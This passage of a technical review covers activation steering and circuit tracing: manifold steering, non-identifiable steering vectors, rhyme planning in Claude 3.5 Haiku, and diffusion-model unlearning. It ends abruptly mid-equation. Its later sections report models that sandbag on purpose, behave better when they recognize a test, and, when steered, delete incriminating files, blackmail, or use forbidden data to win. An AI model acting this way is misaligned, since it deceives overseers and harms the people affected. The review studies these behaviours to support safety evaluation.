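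1. Record Llama 3.1 8B's state at the last token in layer 28, and keep only its 64 main components (the directions along which the states vary most).
2. Average the states of all questions that share an answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the seven points.

The points form a rough loop in the order of the week. To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues pick 50 points along the curve. They insert each point into the model's runs on 16 questions, replacing those 64 components and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. They compare this path with the straight line between the Monday and Thursday averages.

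They score the outputs against a second curve, fitted to the model's natural answers. Each answer is a probability distribution over the seven days plus "other". The distance between an edited output p and a natural one q is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 if the two are identical. For example, suppose an edit makes Monday and Thursday equally likely, and the nearest natural distribution gives Monday 90% and its neighbours 5% each. Only Monday contributes to the sum, and the distance is −log √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.40. A path's score is the sum of its distances to the natural curve at the 50 points, so lower is more natural. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

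| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. Steering along the straight path made probability jump between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle of the path "other" sometimes became more likely than any single day.

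For example, suppose the average states for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and later layers output the day whose average is nearest. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Wednesday is (0, 0), which is 1 away from both days but 2 away from Tuesday. The answer therefore jumps from Monday to Wednesday, whereas a path along the curve goes through Tuesday's average at (0, 2). If the seven days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, a straight path would still give the days in order, though near its middle the nearest average would be only slightly closer than the others. The jumps therefore suggest that the real curve bends through more than two dimensions.

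The scores differ less than the jumps suggest. The straight path's 0.93 for weekdays averages 0.019 per point, so the sum Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) is typically about 98% of its maximum. Most points on the straight path therefore give nearly natural outputs, and the unnatural ones are presumably concentrated where the answer changes. The score also does not penalize the jump itself, because an instant switch from a natural Monday output to a natural Thursday output would score 0.

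The two paths also differ in more than shape. On the straight path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole state, including everything specific to the question, rather than only the 64 components. This could explain some of the difference in scores. A straight path through the same 64 components would isolate the effect of following the curve.

Manifold steering also fails the standard of exact reachability, because a curve contains uncountably many points and prompts can reach only countably many of them. It still produces more natural outputs, which is a good reason to prefer a graded standard.

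### From natural outputs back to states

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 natural output distributions along the output curve and searched for a path of states that would produce them. They started from a straight line and adjusted the path until the edited model's outputs matched the chosen ones. If natural outputs come from the model's natural states, the path should bend towards the curve of natural states.

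It did so in all four tasks. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if every point of the path lies on the curve. R² was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24. This is better evidence than the forward test because the search used only the outputs and the endpoints of the path.

This result is still not evidence that natural outputs require natural states. The R² counts only directions in which the curve extends, so the path could leave the curve in other directions without lowering the R². In the experiments on months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty to keep the search from reaching the right outputs through unusually long states, which would be natural behaviour from an unnatural state.

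Wurgaft and colleagues ran both tests at a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. The results support the claim that later layers read the answer from a state's position along the curve. They don't explain how the model adds four days to Monday, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering such intermediate steps to future work.

### What manifold steering needs

To fit the curve, a researcher must know the concept's possible values, the answer to each question, and whether the values form a line or a loop. The method also works for surfaces. When Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model long random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of words, they could steer its position horizontally with little vertical change, and vertically with little horizontal change. They have not tested concepts such as sycophancy, which have no agreed list of values and do not show up in a single output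 token.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove some of these requirements. They train a network to give each state a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the distance between the outputs those states produce. A straight line between codes then corresponds to a curved path between states. The method needs a list of the concept's tokens, such as the seven days, but no labelled questions or preset order. On the same four tasks, it produced more natural outputs than the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. Because the training uses output distances, natural outputs are weak evidence that the states are natural too.

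Manifold steering also has less of an advantage on ordinary requests. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests how well methods bring a concept into answers to unrelated instructions, with a score from 0 to 2 that combines relevance, fluency, following the instruction and variety. For days of the week, steering along a fitted curve scored highest of all methods in Gemma-3-27B (1.93). In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71, below five methods that sample from a flat subspace around the concept's average state (1.75 to 1.81). No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

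Much of the success of those flat methods came from centring the samples on the average natural state instead of on zero. In Gemma-3-1B, even random samples around that average scored 1.39 over all six concepts, compared with 1.59 for the best method. Random samples did much worse in the other models, so finding the right directions still matters.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can change behaviour exactly as intended without being the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output logit changes as the state moves along each axis. To first order, steering with v at strength α changes the logits by αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same first-order effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.

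If a single output has gradient (2, −1), steering along the vector (1, 0) changes it by 2 per unit of strength. Adding (1, 2), which has no effect on the output, gives (2, 2), which also changes the output by 2 per unit of strength but points 45° away from (1, 0). As long as the steering is weak enough for this first-order estimate to hold, measuring this output can't show which of the two vectors the model normally uses.

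The argument requires directions in which a state can change without changing the output. A model with a single output always has many, but a language model has more logits than a state has numbers, so there may be no direction that leaves every logit unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that there are many such directions from how little the model's states vary over 200 prompts. But 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, however large the model, and a direction in which they don't vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions in which states don't vary are the same as those that don't affect the output.

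Their experiments used five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and scored the text with automatic classifiers. On average, the scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But in another test, adding such a vector shifted the truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7. They attribute this larger shift to noise in the classifiers.

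The logits changed much more than the average classifier scores did. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this second change was smaller than the distance between the logits when steering with the original vector and with a random one, at a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen's five traits. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the logits responded equally in all directions. For Qwen, at least, the perpendicular vectors did affect the output. The experiments show that different vectors can have similar effects on a trait while changing the output in other ways.

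Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide a clearer case in *Activation Flow*. They used a prompt or fine-tuning to create six altered models that answered test questions badly on purpose. They then computed a steering direction from 40 questions with known answers, without using any states from honest runs. Steering with it raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85%, close to the honest models' 92%. Yet this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one found by comparing honest and dishonest runs (median cosine 0.05). In three of the six models the two directions worked about equally well, and in two others only the one computed from the 40 questions worked.

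Their method also indicates how many vectors can have the same effect. Forty questions with four options each have 160 answer logits, while a state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If the 160 logits respond independently to changes in the state, the vectors that produce the same 160 values form a surface with 3,424 dimensions. Researchers could narrow down the vector further by testing more questions or measuring more of the model's output.

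Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting manifolds to natural states could also restrict the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues warned are too flexible. This would exclude directions along which the original model's states never vary. It would not be enough to identify the direction the model uses for a concept, because the average difference between two sets of natural states includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, whether or not later layers use it.

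## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on a less direct way to explain a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers build a second network that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to understand. They derive an explanation from this replacement model, then test it by editing the original. They conclude, among other things, that Haiku can choose a rhyme word before it begins the line that will end with it.

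### Training the replacement

The replacement model keeps the original's attention heads but replaces its MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In their place it has a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output instead of rebuilding a state. Let x_ℓ be the state that layer ℓ receives and y_ℓ the output of the layer's MLP. The transcoder's features at that layer have the activations

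a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where E_ℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the predicted output is

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a₁ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

with a learned matrix D for each pair of layers. Training minimizes

Σ |ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ|² + λ Σ tanh(c |d_i| a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and penalizes wrong predictions. The second runs over features. Here d_i stands for all the output weights of feature i, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features and keeps their number small.

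Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a good part of what the MLP layers compute. When features replace every MLP layer, the errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, replacing them all left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

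### From the replacement to a graph

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore construct a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and measure the error in each reconstruction. They then add this error back, which restores the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes. They also copy the attention patterns and the normalization divisors from the original run. As a result, every state and logit matches the original exactly.

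This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work the same way. Suppose an MLP's output along some direction is 5 and the features account for 4 of it. The error term is then 1, and it stays 1 when the features are edited. If an edit halves the features' contribution, the local replacement model gives 2 + 1 = 3. The original might also give 3, or it might still give 5 because something the transcoder missed determines the output. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the fit can be perfect at that point and poor further away.

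Fixing the attention patterns and divisors makes the interactions between features linear, and an attribution graph displays them. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a fixed number for that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. If "rabbit" receives 3 from a rhyme feature, 1 from "carrot" and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 3.5.

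A full graph can have millions of edges. The researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. The graph doesn't explain the error terms, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It shows what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why the heads attended where they did. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

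### A carrot and a rabbit

The main example is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Haiku completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" showed that at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, combining the rhyme and the subject only when it reached the last word.

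To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, editing one token at a time. The edit changed the probability of the final word only when they made it at the line break.

The graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, contained the same "rabbit" features. These features promoted others that are active before comparisons, as if the model were preparing for "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku write the whole line again, the new line led up to "habit" instead. They estimated the probability of each ending from 500 samples per experiment.

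They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without an injection, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected.

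### What the rewritten lines are evidence for

The researchers edited the model's state only at the line break, yet the words before "rabbit" in the resulting line prepare for it. An edit that only forced the word "rabbit" might have produced "Illuminating the peaceful rabbit" instead. The model must therefore have used the edited state, or something computed from it, to choose the earlier words. A hidden pathway that only raised the score of "rabbit" would not explain that choice.

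The rewritten lines are weaker evidence that the injected feature represents a planned ending. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, so injecting it may work partly like mentioning the colour at the start of the line. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests the injection conveys a topic as well as a word. But a topic alone wouldn't explain why the line so often ended with the exact word.

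The 70% result shows what a feature at the line break can do, not the share of poems in which Haiku plans. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so in that poem the injection overrode the rhyme the model would have chosen. The suppression experiment bears more directly on the original model, because Haiku had activated "rabbit" by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model sometimes doesn't plan.

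### Why the multipliers are large

These edits often go well beyond natural activations. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they inject a feature, they often make it much more active than it typically is. In another experiment on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" to make the model give a synonym when asked for the opposite of "small". They used 6 times the natural activation, though the edit began to work at about 4 times.

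Ameisen and colleagues suspect they have to overcompensate because their edits capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose a planned word normally consists of four equal signals, (1, 1, 1, 1), which later layers add up to 4. If the transcoder has found only the first signal, injecting it at its natural strength gives a total of 1. Injecting it at four times that strength gives (4, 0, 0, 0), which restores the total of 4 but is twice as long as the natural vector. To cancel a word that is already present, the researchers would have to set the first signal to −3, since −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

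In this example, the edited state is unnatural, but later layers process it in their usual way. A large multiplier could instead activate a hidden pathway, so how the model processes the edited state matters more than whether that state is natural.

### Erasing objects from generated images

The drawbacks of large multipliers are clearer in image models. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step and keep a state for each patch of the image. To stop such a model from generating horses, one can find the autoencoder features for horses and give them a negative multiplier wherever they are active.

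Cassano and colleagues compared four versions of this method. For each, they calculated the median multiplier across objects and measured how many edited states had lengths outside the natural range. Natural lengths were concentrated around 100, while some edited states reached 1,000. They then used a vision-language model to judge how many images contained visible artifacts. The last column is for an alternative that uses the features only to locate the object and overwrites those patches with states from elsewhere in the same image.

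| Method | States of unnatural length | Images with artifacts | Images with artifacts after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder for SDXL Turbo | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Artifacts appeared in 1% to 2% of unedited images. The automatic judge seems to have undercounted artifacts from the multipliers. In a set of 150 images, most human raters saw artifacts in 90.7% of those edited with SAEmnesia, compared with 10.0% of those edited by overwriting.

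In three of the four versions, overwriting removed the objects about as well as multipliers did. With G-SAE it worked much better, removing them from 94% of images compared with 78%. The features therefore found horses well, even though multiplying them damaged the image. Cassano and colleagues say overwriting keeps the states within the model's natural distribution. This is true of each patch alone, but the combination can still be unnatural, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a field.

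The share of states with unnatural lengths did not predict the damage very well. G-SAE had almost no states of natural length but the fewest artifacts of the four. The results still show that an edit can pass the benchmark by badly damaging the image, because the benchmark counts an object as erased if a classifier no longer recognizes it.

Haiku's task was harder to pass by accident, because a state damaged by editing would be unlikely to produce a fluent line that leads up to a chosen word. The published lines are mostly fluent, though one describes a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". But fluency doesn't show that the edited states were natural. A direct check would compare the lengths of the edited state vectors at the line break with the lengths of those in ordinary poems.

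### Doubts about the replacement model

Even if the edited states were natural, the graph could describe the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it works in the same way as the original, and they say that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. They tested this by making the same changes to the original 18-layer model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The graphs seem to be a fair guide to which features matter, but less reliable about long chains of steps.

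The way the researchers edit features also guarantees some of the confirmations. They calculate the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally from there. Within the fixed layers, the direct effects on other features have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the rewritten lines. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the reported effect sizes partly reflect that choice.

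The training objective may favour the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The penalty on active features can be lower for such shortcuts. Suppose two features in a chain each write to one layer, and c |d_i| a_i is 1 for both. Their combined penalty is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. A single feature that writes equally strongly to both layers has output weights √2 times as long, so its penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. The study was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

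In the carrot couplet, this casts more doubt on the path from the sound "it" to "rabbit" than on the role of "rabbit" itself. The edits to the original model show directly that the "rabbit" features affect the line, but not that the model computes those features in the order the graph suggests.

### Rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku, but Neuronpedia reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the suppression and injection with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and the prompt stopped just before the last word of the fourth. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected "around". The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when Jacopin injected it at the last token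 of the prompt, but stayed near 0.00000005 at every other position.

The first version of the paper called that last token the planning site. According to a correction from July 2026, the same edit has no effect at the line break in either model. At the last token there was only one word left to write, so the experiment can't show planning. Jacopin had also selected features whose output weights most strongly promote a particular word, and injecting such a feature just before the output will tend to produce that word. The rewritten lines in Haiku help to rule out this kind of forced token. Six other methods, including patching, never produced the intended rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

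*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found better evidence without a transcoder. The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they steered the model by adding 1.5 times the difference between the families' average states at a single token. In most models, the edited lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unedited lines ended in the right one. After a first line ending in "wing", steering changed Gemma 2 9B's next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

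To test whether the earlier words had changed to suit the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unedited lines. The words before the rhyme therefore led up to it even without the first line. Similarly, in questions whose answer needs "a" or "an", steering the model towards "heart" instead of "eye" changed the article the model wrote before the noun.

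However, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word is much like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with. The other models may attend to that word as they write, without storing a choice at the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched whole states between poems with different rhymes instead of using multipliers. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the state at the line break than from the next token's state. But patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, and its effect in the other models was close to zero. At layer 33, 63% of Gemma 3 27B's lines took the source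 poem's rhyme, with a wide uncertainty range (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of poems. Patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in every model.

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this handover to five attention heads. They ran the original poem with only the rhyme word's state replaced and recorded what the five heads output at the line break. Inserting just those outputs into an otherwise unedited run changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, nearly as many as patching the whole state.

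This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can store a rhyme at the line break and use it, because the patched state comes from a real poem and needs no amplification. It also shows that being able to read the rhyme there doesn't prove that a model uses it. Anthropic could run the same test on Haiku by copying the state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. If whole lines changed to fit the new rhyme, the large multipliers would no longer be a reason to doubt that Haiku stores its choice there.

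## Steering models to act as if they were not being tested

Before releasing a model, developers test it in invented situations where it could do harm, such as by deleting incriminating files. The model may recognize that a situation is invented and behave better than it would with real users. In that case, a good result doesn't show how the model will act in deployment.

One response is to look for a direction in the model's states that represents recognition of being tested, steer against it, and run the test again. If misconduct stays rare, the developer has some reason to expect good behaviour in deployment too. This uses the steered model's behaviour in a contrived scenario to predict the original model's behaviour in a real one. Mishra and colleagues' proof implies that almost surely no real situation produces the steered states, but the prediction depends only on the two models acting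 alike.

### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports such an experiment. Its main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which are long scenarios where the model could serve its own interests by, for example, deleting files or falsifying records. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of cases that it seemed to be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action.

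The researchers had some reason to think that the model's internal states represented that it was being tested even when its text did not mention it. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with a snapshot from earlier in training, and found that features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation on the honeypots had grown most. They recorded activations on the prompts alone, so the features could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about testing.

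They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, by choosing each token from the scores

logits = new + α(new − old)

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier. Suppose that at some point in a scenario the log-odds of remarking on a test are −4 in the old model (a probability of 2%) and −1 in the new one (27%). Adding the difference, 3, to the new model's log-odds gives amplified log-odds of 2 (88%). Amplification can reveal a tendency that rarely appears in the new model's text, but it can't show whether that tendency affects what the new model does.

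The researchers steered against 14 vectors at every token. Ten were autoencoder features. Four of these had grown during training and were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. One of these six was labelled "living in a simulation or dream".

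The remaining four vectors came from contrasting pairs of prompts. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the last-token state of the ordinary prompt from that of the prompt about testing or fiction. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In another, which Anthropic calls Testing vs. Conversation, one prompt described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user.

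Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent, and discarded garbled transcripts. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen ones. The four contrast vectors varied in length, so the random features did not match them exactly.

### Fewer mentions of testing, and sometimes more misconduct

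All the vectors made the model mention testing significantly less often. The most effective vector raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots to 8–9%, while the rate with most of the others was zero or between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions.

| Evaluation | Runs that mention testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate under steering |
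|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The highest rate is unlikely to be due to chance, because steering with ten random features on 100 prompts each produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs. The lower rates are less certain, since 1% of the honeypots is one prompt, and the increase on research sabotage was one or a few cases in 50.

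Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots than unsteered Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. If steering had stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing tests at all, the comparison would have put it at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 kept whatever ability it had to recognize them. But the experiment measured only what the model wrote about testing, so Sonnet 4.5 could still have recognized some tests without writing about it.

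The earlier snapshot responded more strongly to steering. Almost every vector reduced its mentions of testing to zero, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that recognizing tests explains some of the model's improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on recognizing them.

In one honeypot, an AI assistant had shared a company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a log entry. The original model refused emphatically and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against Testing vs. Conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model deleted the files without first reasoning about whether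 to do so, which is unusual for misaligned actions in unsteered runs. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every action the scenario offers, or may have impaired its reasoning.

Impaired reasoning is a less convincing explanation for another case. Anthropic also ran longer audits, in which a second model invents a situation and converses with the model under test. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 was offered user data marked "Do Not Use" that would help it win a competition between models. The original model left the data out, citing the warning, the users' privacy and the law. After being steered against "fake or suspicious content", the model wrote that using the data would violate the policy, but used it anyway to improve its score. It could evidently still recognize the rule but had stopped giving it enough weight, and a loss of suspicion is only one possible reason for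 that.

Across 50 such audits, steering against this feature or against the fictional-scenario vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### Looking for the same link in unedited runs

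The steering results show that the chosen features can affect misconduct. To look for signs that they also affect it normally, Anthropic ran the earlier snapshot without steering, ten times on each honeypot, which gave 1,000 transcripts. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few runs without a mention remained for comparison.

In runs where the model did not mention a test, the activations of the four features that had grown during training predicted whether it would misbehave weakly, but better than chance. Activations on the prompt alone were even weaker predictors. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

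This check is valuable because it examines the original network, but it can only show a correlation. Some honeypots may be both more contrived and more obviously wrong to go along with. The features would then be more active on the prompts where the model refuses, even if contrivance had no influence on the refusal. Activations on the prompt can't rule this out, because they are the same in all ten runs of a given prompt and can only distinguish one prompt from another.

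### One effective vector in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the experiment with four contrast vectors and a better-matched control. Testing vs. Conversation and the fictional-scenario vector are similar to those for Sonnet 4.5. The other two use system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) from a paper by Hua and colleagues. Each is the average difference between prompts that indicate an evaluation and prompts that indicate ordinary use. One also adds a generic user message and takes the state at its last token.

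As a control, the researchers built vectors in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to AI or ethics, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These are a fairer comparison for contrast vectors than random features, because any pair of sentences produces a difference with the structure of real states.

The researchers took a vector from every layer and scaled them all together so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of a state in the middle layer. They steered at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest they could use before the model began to produce strange text. If they added the vectors at every layer, as later researchers did when they repeated the method, the total change could have been much larger than a tenth of a state's length, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

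Of the four vectors, only Testing vs. Conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, and it also reduced mentions of testing. The model steered with this vector misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors, like the controls, had much smaller effects on both measures. In three separate tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero under every vector, although mentions of testing sometimes fell substantially.

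For the near-zero results to be evidence that Opus 4.6 would behave well if it believed the situation was real, the steering must have removed its belief that it was being tested as well as its remarks about the test. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail scenario by steering against Testing vs. Conversation and using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's states in words, on 50 random tokens of each transcript. Steering nearly eliminated spoken recognition of the test. It also substantially reduced unspoken recognition, but the rate remained fairly high.

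That rate could be too high, because the researchers counted a transcript if the oracle's description of any of its 50 tokens suggested awareness of an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of transcripts in which the model had no such awareness. The fall in the rate under steering is better evidence than the level that remained. Still, the result doesn't establish that the steered model believed the scenario was real.

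The same uncertainty affects a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 against recognizing tests or against refusing, its scores on two sets of biology questions stayed about the same. Either the model was not sandbagging, or it still recognized the test well enough after steering to continue sandbagging.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the audit results. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in deployment than the unsteered audits indicate. Or the model may detect misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, which it would also do with real users. In that case, steering the model away from recognizing tests removes a safeguard it would have in deployment, and the steered audits overstate the danger.

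Anthropic included another experiment on inhibiting these representations in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Sentences about a bookshelf

Outside researchers can steer models whose weights are public, which Claude's are not. In 2026 the Model Transparency Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the Opus 4.6 method on the open model GLM-5. This account is based on Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labelled as AI-generated.

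The team used the blackmail scenario and steered GLM-5 at all layers at once. They monitored its scores on mathematics problems and on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, to make sure it remained capable. One steering vector came from Hua and colleagues' evaluation prompts. Several others were controls, including one from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf".

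The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector meant to suppress recognition of tests. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf often led the model to say that it was being evaluated, and it then did not blackmail anyone. General damage to the model would not explain this difference well, because damage would probably have similar effects in both directions.

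Other effects were irregular. Stronger steering did not always produce more of the same change. One vector could reduce mentions of testing and also reduce misconduct in runs where the model did not mention testing, but on the simple account, misconduct should rise once the model stops suspecting a test.

According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and elsewhere, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them for safety claims. The team also tried vectors meant to change the purpose GLM-5 attributes to a test, for example from measuring safety to measuring capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to suppress recognition of the test.

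The bookshelf vector changed how often GLM-5 mentioned testing and also affected blackmail, although nothing about shelves suggests either. This undermines the practice of judging a vector by the sentences used to make it. It does not prove that the intended vector worked by accident, because the bookshelf vector may happen to contain part of the direction for recognizing tests, and both vectors could have changed blackmail through that recognition.

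This matters for an objection Anthropic had raised against its own experiment on Sonnet 4.5, that a vector might combine recognition of tests with something that directly promotes good behaviour. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because its sentence pairs do not refer to good or bad conduct and its features did not appear to encode ethics. The sentences about the shelf do not refer to conduct either.

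### What an unrelated vector can exclude

Let r be how strongly the model treats a situation as a test, and m the log-odds that it misbehaves. If both respond to steering in a straight line, then

Δm = −cΔr + d

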